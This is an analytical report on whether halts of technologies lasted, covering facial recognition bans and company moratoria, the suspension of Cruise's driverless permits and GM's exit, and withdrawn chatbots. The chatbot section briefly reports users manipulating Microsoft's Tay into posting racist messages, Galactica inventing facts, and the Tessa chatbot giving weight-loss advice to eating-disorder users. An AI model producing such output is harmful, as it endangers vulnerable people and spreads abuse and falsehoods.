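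Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must pass its own law to allow any of these uses, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency, police can start before getting approval if they apply within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

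These rules are close to those proposed under the authority view, because the police must persuade someone else before they use the system. They are also stricter than New Orleans's rules, from which the council dropped the judge's role. But they treat searches of recorded footage differently, and each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined for breaking them.

### Which features went with lasting

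| Halt | End date | Who had to stop | Who could end it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | None | City departments | Supervisors or voters | Lasted, with known breaches |
| Boston, 2020 | None | City departments | City council | Lasted, with no reported repeal |
| Portland, Oregon, 2020 | None | City departments and businesses open to the public | City council | Lasted, with no reported repeal |
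| New York State schools, 2020 | Replaced by a ban in 2023 | Schools | Education commissioner or legislature | Lasted, with no reported reversal |
| Vermont, 2020 | None | Police statewide | Legislature | Lasted, with an added exception |
| New Orleans, 2020 | None | City agencies | City council | Lapsed in 2022 |
| Virginia, 2021 | None | Local police | Legislature | Restarted in 2022 under new rules |
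| California, 2020 | January 2023 | Police, for body cameras only | Expired without a vote to repeal it | Lapsed in 2023 |

A halt with an end date was easier to lose, but it did not always lapse. California's ban expired, while the moratorium in New York's schools became a ban after a study and a decision by a state official. The outcomes may have differed because New York had made someone responsible for deciding what would follow the moratorium.

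Broader bans were not clearly more or less likely to last. Portland's ban covered the most organisations and lasted, while California's covered only body cameras and lapsed. The level of government may matter more, since two of the three statewide halts on police use ended and lawmakers narrowed the third. A state ban closes a larger market than a city ban, which gives companies more reason to lobby against it.

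Enforcement was weak in both San Francisco and Austin, yet neither city repealed its ban. Weak enforcement may help a ban survive, because police who can get a search from a neighbouring force have less reason to campaign for repeal. If so, how long a ban lasted would be poor evidence of how well it worked. Narrow exceptions may be a more legitimate way to help a ban survive, as Vermont's seems to have done.

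In most of these cases, the body that passed the ban could also repeal it. City councils and legislatures are independent of the police, but they must still respond to voters worried about crime. New Orleans counts against the simplest form of the authority view, because its council could have refused a restart but chose not to. New York's schools fit the view better, because an official whom no school district controlled made the decision. But the schools could keep using guards and locked doors, so they also fit the sceptical view that halts last when stopping means giving up little.

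Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations. Even if each of the five features had only two values, they could combine in 32 ways. San Francisco, Boston and Portland are also among the most liberal cities in the country, and their politics could explain both why they passed strict bans and why they kept them. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to follow all the local bans, including obscure ones, and compare places with similar politics and similar changes in crime.

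## Companies that stopped selling or using facial recognition

In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on selling facial recognition, although no law required them to and several competitors kept selling it. Their promises are a test of whether companies keep to voluntary limits when rivals don't adopt them.

### The audits

Much of the pressure on these companies came from research into a related kind of software. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, where women hold many seats and skin colour varies widely. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. The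 products made these errors:

| Group | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Taken alone, Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.3 percent would have hidden most of the problem. Differences in photo quality between countries don't explain the gap between groups. Among the South African members alone, whose portraits were fairly uniform, the products misclassified 24 to 36 percent of darker-skinned women, but less than 2 percent of lighter-skinned people of either sex.

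The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017, two months before the press reported them. All three released new versions within about seven months. In August 2018 a follow-up audit tested these on the same portraits, along with products from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The gap in error rates between Microsoft's best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, and IBM's halved to about 17. Amazon's software misclassified no lighter-skinned men but 31 percent of darker-skinned women. Public criticism may have pushed the first three companies to improve, but nobody had measured Amazon's earlier performance, so the comparison can't show whether Amazon improved less.

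IBM and Microsoft both cited *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, disputed the follow-up study. It objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of the software and had not disclosed a confidence threshold. It also argued that they had tested the wrong feature, since guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a mugshot. AWS recommended that police accept only matches in which the software was at least 99 percent confident.

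Amazon was right about the difference between the tasks, and Buolamwini and Gebru had left identification to future research. But the 2019 US government study found a similar problem in many face-matching algorithms, with false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. And Amazon's threshold would protect people only if police used it.

At least 25 AI researchers signed a letter in April 2019 asking Amazon to stop selling its facial recognition software to police, as Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology*. Amazon kept selling it to them for another year.

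### Three promises in four days

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (IBM, 2020). He said IBM opposed using any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He did not define "general purpose" or say when or under what conditions IBM might offer the software again. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In wake of George Floyd's death, IBM gets out* (2020), the decision was unlikely to hurt IBM's profits because lesser-known companies already dominated government contracts.

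Two days later, Amazon began a one-year moratorium on police use of its software, Rekognition. Amazon said in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules. Organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using the software. Advocacy groups called the moratorium a "public relations stunt", as Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*.

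On 11 June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". Microsoft was not selling it to any of them at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Of the three, only Amazon is known to have given up existing US police customers.

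The audits had been public for more than a year, so the protests most likely explain why the companies acted when they did. But the audits had given critics evidence of racial bias, which made facial recognition an obvious target.

Microsoft set the most demanding condition for resuming sales to police, because only Congress could pass the law it required. The condition was also rather vague, since Microsoft could decide for itself whether a law was grounded in human rights. And Microsoft assumed that police should eventually be able to buy the software. Joy Buolamwini, who had led *Gender Shades*, was less willing to assume that, warning that even accurate systems could enable mass surveillance and discourage dissent.

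### Whether the companies kept their word

In May 2021, Amazon extended its moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software "until further notice" without giving a reason (Dastin, 2021, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*). The extension removed the end date but set no condition for lifting the moratorium, so Amazon could end it at any time.

Amazon's moratorium on police use of its facial recognition, announced in 2020, was still in force in 2023. That year, an Amazon spokeswoman described it more narrowly, as covering the use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature by police departments in connection with criminal investigations" (Wilding, 2023, *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*).

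In January 2024 FedScoop found that the FBI was starting Project Tyr, which involved Amazon's Rekognition. Neither Amazon nor the Department of Justice would say whether the project included facial recognition. Rekognition also analyses other things in images and video, so the project may not have violated the moratorium. FedScoop (2026) reported that the FBI's list of AI uses grew from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025 and included facial recognition, but that doesn't show that Amazon supplied it.

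Microsoft also kept its promise. In 2023 its policy still prohibited use of its face service "by or for state or local police in the US". That wording does not cover federal agencies or foreign police, and arguably neither did the original promise. There is no report that either company has since resumed selling face matching to US police departments.

IBM's promise is harder to assess. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported in August 2020 that IBM would build a platform that would let British police search their databases, including for face matches. In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract for another Home Office system. The system would start with fingerprints, then add face matching for immigration and eventually for police.

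IBM told Wilding that this was consistent with its promise, because the system was not for mass surveillance and couldn't accept video. The system would compare pictures of suspects with a database. But in September 2020 IBM had described this kind of search, which compares one face with many, as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance".

IBM may not be supplying the matching algorithm. The contract notice mentions "strategic facial matching for law enforcement", and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) identifies an algorithm from the French company Idemia as the one intended for a national service of that kind. If so, IBM could truthfully say it still doesn't sell a general-purpose product. Its halt has lasted if the objection was to selling off-the-shelf software, but not if it was to helping police search databases of faces.

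### Who supplied the police

Most police forces didn't need to find new suppliers in June 2020. Many US agencies already used NEC of Japan, Idemia or the German company Cognitec, and fewer had worked with Amazon. Clearview AI was also selling to police, although even before the protests US senators had begun scrutinising how it gathered its photographs.

British police still relied mainly on NEC, Cognitec and Idemia for facial recognition in 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science research office. By March, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition. This growth shows that British police could expand their use without Amazon or Microsoft. It isn't evidence that the American companies' promises failed, because those promises were mostly about American police.

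VentureBeat's *Microsoft won't sell police facial recognition until there's a national law* reports Smith's earlier warning that if responsible companies left the market to others, the people they wanted to protect might not benefit. The British tests give his warning mixed support. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the national database searches used Cognitec's algorithm, which produced false matches much more often for Black and Asian people. Idemia's algorithm showed no significant demographic differences. A less famous supplier could therefore be better or worse, and police had little reason to choose the fairer one unless someone tested both.

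### Meta's return to face matching

In November 2021 Meta stopped using facial recognition to identify people in Facebook photographs and suggest their names. It said it would delete the templates, or numerical descriptions that software uses to compare faces, of more than a billion people, though it kept the underlying algorithm. Meta cited public concern and unclear regulation, but it had also just paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law.

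In October 2024 Meta announced it was testing face matching again, to detect scam ads that used celebrities' pictures and to help people get back into locked accounts. It said it would delete the face data after each comparison. These uses are much narrower than searching everyone's photographs, so they don't by themselves reverse the 2021 shutdown.

Smart glasses could revive the original objection in a stronger form. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned a feature, called "Name Tag" internally, to help wearers identify people around them. Facebook's old system worked on uploaded photographs, whereas glasses can capture anyone within view, and a passer-by may not know that the wearer is looking them up. Meta could plan such a feature because it had not committed in its 2021 announcement to any condition for bringing facial recognition back, let alone one that someone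 else would judge.

### The order against Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid voluntarily stopped using facial recognition in July 2020. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using the technology for security or surveillance for five years. The agency alleged that false matches had led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers, and that these errors were more common in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The agency also required Rite Aid to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

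Amazon could lift its moratorium with an announcement, while Rite Aid would have risked penalties for breaking the order. To use biometric surveillance after the five years, Rite Aid would also have needed a programme to test for errors and protect customers. But the order applied only to Rite Aid, so competing retailers could still use facial recognition.

The Rite Aid case can't show how well such an order would have held up. Rite Aid had stopped using the technology more than three years before the agency acted, and it closed its last stores in October 2025, with about three years of the moratorium left. Amazon's and Microsoft's promises have already lasted longer than the order did while Rite Aid was in business. This is some evidence against the authority view, which predicts that a company free to decide when to restart will tend to do so. But police sales were a tiny part of each company's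 business, so neither had much reason to resume them.

### Did the promises change anything?

A sceptic could argue that the promises changed little because police could buy the same service elsewhere. This is convincing for Microsoft, which had no US police customers to cut off, and fairly convincing for IBM. For Amazon, it depends on whether its former police customers switched to another supplier, which can't be determined from the overall size of the market.

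Others think the promises mattered because they changed what was acceptable. Mutale Nkonde, a researcher who runs the non-profit AI for the People, argued that IBM had made it "socially unacceptable" for companies to tweet support for Black Lives Matter while working with the police. Christopher Padilla, an IBM vice-president, also lobbied Congress to pass the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, a police reform bill, but it did not pass.

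City laws offer little support for this reading. San Francisco passed its ban a year before the promises, and Buolamwini was already testifying for Boston's ban on 9 June, before Amazon or Microsoft had announced anything. The promises may still have won some votes, but the same protests were putting pressure on companies and councils at the same time. In Britain, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans in November for new legislation and an independent watchdog. Because this came more than six years after the American promises, a court defeat and the rapid spread of live scanning are more likely causes.

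Even supporters of the halts wanted more than voluntary action. When Amazon extended its moratorium, the ACLU (2021) called for an end to police use of facial recognition "regardless which company is selling it". Smith also said that Congress needed to act.

Purchasing records and search logs from Amazon's former police customers, such as the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, could largely show whether other vendors replaced Amazon. If those agencies bought another product and ran as many searches as before, Amazon's moratorium only changed their supplier. If their searches fell and stayed low compared with those of similar agencies that had always used NEC or Idemia, the moratorium reduced use.

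The effect on laws would be harder to establish. Researchers could compare draft bills and vote counts from before and after 8 June 2020, and ask lawmakers who changed their minds what persuaded them. To study the effect on norms, they could check whether smaller vendors tightened their terms or turned down police contracts after the three announcements, especially where doing so cost a substantial share of their revenue.

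## Cruise: how a permit suspension became a permanent exit

Unlike Amazon, Cruise needed a regulator's permission to restart. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and its cars never returned to driverless service in the state. But the DMV never had to refuse a restart, because General Motors (GM), which owned about 80 percent of Cruise, abandoned the business first.

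Cruise had charged passengers in San Francisco for driverless rides since June 2022, and city officials complained that its cars got in the way of emergency crews, construction workers and public transport. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission still allowed Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to operate across the city around the clock. Within days, two Cruise cars were in collisions. The DMV first responded with a milder measure than the permit suspension that came later. Smart Cities Dive reports that it asked Cruise to halve its operations in the city, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

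### The crash

At about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman on a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car ran over the woman, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over.

Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out why its car had moved again, and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine what its staff had told officials. Cruise (2024) published both reviews that January. Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's own data:

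| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The software tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly until they collided, but it didn't predict that she would end up in the Cruise car's lane. It lost track of her as she fell. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate a collision detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact.

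Because of that mistake, the car followed its instructions for a side collision, which were to pull over out of traffic. After a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this, so the car set off again. It stopped only after one of its rear wheels turned out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

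Exponent thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman either. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. Exponent found no broken sensor or other hardware fault, which made the problem more serious in one way, because every car with the same software could make the same mistake. Its analysis relied on data from Cruise and did not cover the company's overall safety record.

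### What Cruise told officials

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had received information about the dragging. Staff met four groups of officials that day: the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator), the DMV together with the highway patrol, and finally San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments. They planned to play a 45-second video of the crash at each meeting and answer questions, but not to bring up the dragging themselves.

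Quinn Emanuel concluded that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted the video in the first three meetings. It played properly in the fourth, and the officials quickly noticed that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. They asked to see it again, and Cruise played it up to half a dozen times.

The DMV's officials recalled that the video they saw had ended when the car first stopped. A forensic check of the presenter's computer couldn't confirm or rule this out, but one of Cruise's own participants agreed with the DMV. The officials learned of the dragging from another agency, which a Bloomberg report cited by Smart Cities Dive identified as NHTSA. On 13 October, Cruise showed officials a longer version of the video that left out the clearest camera angles. They insisted on the original 45-second video, and Cruise first gave them a copy later that day.

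NHTSA received the video on the first day, but Cruise's written reports to the agency did not mention the dragging until 3 November. Cruise left a paralegal to decide whether the second of those reports needed updating. He asked colleagues if there was any news, misread a reply about the woman's medical condition, and filed the report unchanged.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone meant to mislead them. It argued that Cruise was unlikely to have sent the video to one agency while trying to hide the same facts from another. That is a fairly good argument about the meetings, but it doesn't explain the written reports. The firm also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

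There is reason for caution about the law firm's conclusions, because its clients were Cruise and GM and it did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but left out GM's entirely. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. The charge concerned a written report, while Quinn Emanuel's argument was mostly about the meetings, but the admission still makes the firm's conclusions look generous to Cruise.

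### The suspension order

The DMV suspended two permits, one for carrying the public and one for testing without a driver. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the first permit gives two legal grounds. The department had determined from the car's behavior that Cruise's vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation". It also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information by failing to disclose that the car had moved again.

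To suspend the testing permit, the DMV relied partly on a rule against acts or omissions that create "an unreasonable risk to the public". It reasoned that Cruise's silence at the meeting was itself a danger, because the department could not judge whether the cars were safe if the company left out important facts. A permit regulator depends heavily on what the operator tells it, as would a regulator that licensed frontier models.

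The suspension had no end date. Cruise could request a hearing within five days, and the DMV would then have 21 days to hold one, but the cars had to stay off the road in the meantime. Police could impound any that didn't. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could get its permits back only by showing, "to the department's satisfaction", that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies".

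The DMV also sent Cruise eight requests. Among other things, Cruise had to explain what caused the crash, show how it had tested any fixes, describe changes to its training and safety procedures, and explain why it had not shared complete data at the start. The DMV set no pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate, so Cruise knew what to submit but not how good its answers had to be. The requests were harder to satisfy on a technicality than Virginia's accuracy rule for police facial recognition, but they left Cruise and its investors with little idea how long a return would take.

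The Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's passenger permit too, KQED reports. Neither agency had power over Cruise's cars in Texas or Arizona, but on 27 October Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere. Cruise described the pause as a way to rebuild public trust. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 16 October, which was probably another reason for the pause.

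On 2 November, about a month after the crash, Cruise filed a recall covering the driving systems in 950 vehicles. The recall included a fix for the immediate fault, a software update that Cruise said would have kept the car still after the crash. Cruise later also stopped driving its cars with people at the wheel while it reviewed its operations.

### The penalties

The California Public Utilities Commission accused Cruise of withholding the full details of the crash for 15 days. Cruise offered to pay $75,000, but a judge at the commission asked why it shouldn't pay $112,500, the daily maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Cruise raised its offer to that figure, and the commission approved the settlement in June 2024, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist (2024) adds that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, and that Cruise had paid the injured woman $8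 million.

The federal penalties were larger. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 required Cruise to pay $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports. It also required Cruise to report every 90 days for two years on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four more that needed extra detail. The criminal case brought a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

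These three penalties total $2,112,500. GM later expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving the robotaxi business, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. At that rate, one day's savings would exceed all three penalties combined, so the penalties can't explain why GM left.

### The return that GM cut short

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned during the halt, and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff. Its workforce before the cuts was almost 4,000, according to Fortune (2024).

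Cruise then began to return in stages. In April 2024 it announced that people would drive its cars in Phoenix, Arizona, to map the roads (Cruise, 2024). In May its cars began driving themselves there again, with a safety driver ready to take over, and by June they were doing so in Dallas too. In September Cruise sent human-driven mapping cars to Mountain View and Sunnyvale, California, and said it hoped to test up to five self-driving cars with safety drivers that autumn (Engadget's *Cruise resumes operations in California, thankfully with human drivers* (2024)). It didn't need the suspended permits for the Californian tests, because the DMV had left in place the company's permit for testing with a safety driver.

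In October 2024 Cruise restarted limited driverless testing in Houston. GM told investors it expected Cruise to return to commercial driverless service but had not decided when, Fortune (2024) reported that month. Seven weeks later, on 10 December, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and move Cruise's engineers into its work on driver assistance for private cars.

### What made the exit permanent

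In *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) and related statements, GM cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. It did not blame the suspension. That omission proves little, because companies rarely like to attribute an expensive exit to their own misconduct, but the financial reasons were real.

Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. It was far from covering its costs even before the crash. Silicon UK puts GM's own investment at $2.4 billion, while Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) puts it at more than $10 billion. The lower figure may leave out some of the money GM spent covering Cruise's losses.

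The suspension itself probably did less damage than its side effects. It applied only in California, where Cruise could have kept testing with safety drivers. But the DMV also accused Cruise of misleading it, which damaged the company's reputation everywhere, and the loss of trust led to a national halt. Restoring that trust took new managers, two outside reviews and months of repeated testing. GM paid for all this while Cruise brought in almost no revenue.

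Competition made the delay more damaging for Cruise. Waymo kept operating and was expanding into more cities by the time GM left, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Cruise was one of two driverless services in San Francisco when it last carried passengers there, but if it had returned in 2025, it would have had to catch up with Waymo.

The halt would probably not have been permanent if Cruise had been cheap to run or profitable. Cruise had a fix for the fault, had replaced its leaders, and was already testing without drivers in Texas, so a profitable company would have had every reason to answer the DMV's questions and wait. The losses would not have been enough alone either, since GM had put up with heavy losses for seven years before the suspension and stopped within 14 months of it. The most likely explanation is that the suspension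 delayed profits so much that GM lost patience.

This makes Cruise an awkward case for the authority view. The DMV stopped the cars 22 days after the crash without first having to win a lawsuit, which shows how quickly a permit regulator can act. But GM pulled out before the DMV had ruled on a restart, so it is unknown whether the department would have kept the suspension in place if the company had continued to press for one. The sceptical view fits the ending better because GM saved money by keeping the cars off the road.

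Whether the halt lasted depends on whose objection you consider. The DMV objected to Cruise's cars and to its lack of candour, and those cars never returned to driverless service in California, so in that sense the halt lasted. The Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, had campaigned against driverless vehicles more generally. From their point of view the halt did not last, because Waymo replaced Cruise.

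### Uber and Waymo

Uber's self-driving programme came to a similar end. In March 2018 one of its test cars, with a safety driver on board, killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber initially stopped testing in every city, including Pittsburgh, although Chappidi and Singh mention cars still running there. Arizona's governor then suspended Uber's permission to test in the state. Uber never resumed there, but it restarted in Pittsburgh that December with human operators on board. Two years later it agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company.

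Uber had already restarted when it left the business, and no regulator was keeping its cars off the road in Pittsburgh. This supports the idea that a halt is much more likely to become permanent when the owner is losing money and can save money by quitting.

Waymo faced a narrower halt in 2026. On 11 November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported on 18 November that Waymo's cars were still running on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week.

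As with Cruise, a California order led Waymo to stop in other states too. But the order covered only the roads where the problem had occurred, so Waymo could keep most of its business while it worked on a solution. By 30 November it had issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). As of early December, there were no reports that California had lifted the freeway restriction.

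### Why driverless cars kept running

California licenses each driverless-car company separately, so the DMV could suspend Cruise without restricting Waymo. The suspension did little to slow the industry, according to figures from the California Public Utilities Commission. Companies reported more than 672,000 driverless miles in the state from June to August 2023. They reported more than one million in the next three months, although Cruise was off the road for more than a third of that time, and more than two million from March to May 2024.

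Stopping Cruise but not Waymo was reasonable if the problem was specific to Cruise. Exponent traced the dragging to Cruise's software and map, and there was no evidence that Waymo's cars would have made the same mistake or that Waymo had misled the DMV. Stopping both companies would have punished Waymo for Cruise's failings, though it would have made more sense if all driverless cars had shared the fault.

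Selective suspension also gives companies a strong reason to be honest with the regulator, because a suspended company loses customers to its rivals. But it does not address the objection that driverless cars should not be on public roads at all. San Francisco's city attorney asked the Public Utilities Commission to reconsider its approval of both companies, but this wider complaint had little effect, as Waymo's later growth shows.

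### The cost of stopping a safer driver

Supporters of driverless cars argue that a halt can lead to more deaths. If the cars crash less often than people do, and passengers go back to human drivers during the halt, there will be more crashes. Cruise made a version of this argument, pointing out that more than 40,000 people die on US roads each year.

Waymo's record gives the argument some support. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

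However, Waymo produced the figure, and it depends on which human drivers are used for comparison, since crash rates vary by city, road type and time of day. A result drawn largely from city streets may also be weak evidence about safety on freeways, where speeds are higher and where California found the problem.

It also doesn't establish how many deaths the cars prevent. US drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be involved in about three over 270 million miles. That is too few to tell whether a lower count reflects a much safer car or luck. Injury crashes are far more common, so they give a clearer result.

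Waymo's record doesn't defend Cruise either, because the two companies had different software. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles when its car dragged the woman. Human drivers would be involved in about 0.06 deaths on average over that distance, so taking such a small fleet off the road would have led to very few extra deaths even if its cars had been perfect. It could have led to more by delaying the widespread use of driverless cars, but Waymo's expansion made up for at least some of that delay.

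A self-driving car that is safer than a human driver on average may still have a dangerous fault that its maker can fix. A regulator should compare the crashes the fault would cause before the repair with the extra crashes people would cause by driving instead. If the regulator restricts the cars only on freeways, there will be few of those extra crashes. The comparison requires reliable crash data, and by October 2023 the DMV no longer trusted Cruise to supply it.

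## Withdrawn chatbots: which came back and which did not

A company that withdraws a chatbot can often switch it back on the same day, so a quick withdrawal may only be temporary. Cruise, by contrast, would have needed a permit, trustworthy crash data and a lot more money to put its cars back on the road.

Like other consumer products, chatbots are easy to withdraw because users can post screenshots of failures and few other systems depend on them. A single operator also normally runs the chatbot on its own servers, so it has nothing to recall from customers. Publicity makes a difference. Johnson and colleagues found that owners who handled a complaint in private were significantly less likely to fix the problem or abandon the system.

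### Three that never returned

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on 23 March 2016. The BBC's *Tay* reports that some users worked together to make it post racist messages, and that Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. It had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and promised to bring Tay back only when it was "confident we can better anticipate malicious intent". Apart from a brief accidental return a week later, Tay has stayed offline. Microsoft gave up very little, because Tay was an experiment in entertainment. It also kept XiaoIce, the chatbot that had inspired Tay, running for about 40 million people in China.

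Meta's Galactica was a language model for scientific work, such as summarising papers. Users of its public demo in November 2022 soon posted examples of convincing nonsense it had produced. Three days after announcing the model, the team said it had "paused the demo for now" (*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, 2022). *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) attributes the pause to the model's invented facts and disappointing performance.

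Meta never brought back the Galactica demo, but it did not withdraw the model itself. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) pointed out in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the code. Meta AI's (2022) model page was still online in 2026.

Bad answers alone did not force Meta to take down the Galactica demo. Three months earlier, it had defended launching another chatbot, BlenderBot 3, that sometimes gave antisemitic replies (Meyer, 2022, *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'*). Less than two weeks after the Galactica demo ended, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up, and kept it online.

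### How Tessa came to give diet advice

The US National Eating Disorders Association had a helpline with six paid employees and about 200 volunteers. Nearly 70,000 people had contacted it in the previous year, according to Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*. The association planned to close the helpline and direct people to other resources, including its chatbot, Tessa. The plan fell apart in the spring of 2023:

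1. On 31 March, the association's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers that the helpline was closing. News of the decision became public on 24 May.
2. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tested Tessa and published the results. It had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned.
3. Sarah Chase, the association's head of communications, called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie".
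4. Maxwell produced screenshots. Chase apologised and deleted her comments, as Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reports.
5. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, the association took Tessa down "until further notice". The helpline was due to close two days later.

Chase may have believed her denial, since she had earlier told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script". That was true at first. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) explains that the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues built Tessa to use only prewritten answers, because they thought AI was not ready for these patients. But in 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa free of charge, added a feature that could write new answers. Cass's chief executive said the association's contract covered the change.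 Thompson said nobody had told the association, and that it would not have approved.

The prewritten answers may not have been safe either. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder charity sent the association screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over crisps. Cass said this wording came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied her team had written it. Cass or the association removed the wording, and Tessa stayed online another seven months. Maxwell's public complaint got Tessa taken offline in a day, which fits what Johnson and colleagues found.

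Thompson said the removal would last only until staff could fix the "bug", but there is no report that Tessa returned. Cass could presumably have gone back to prewritten answers, so the association's loss of trust was probably a bigger obstacle than the repair. The helpline did not come back when the chatbot was withdrawn, so people who had relied on the helpline lost both services.

### Companies that brought a chatbot back

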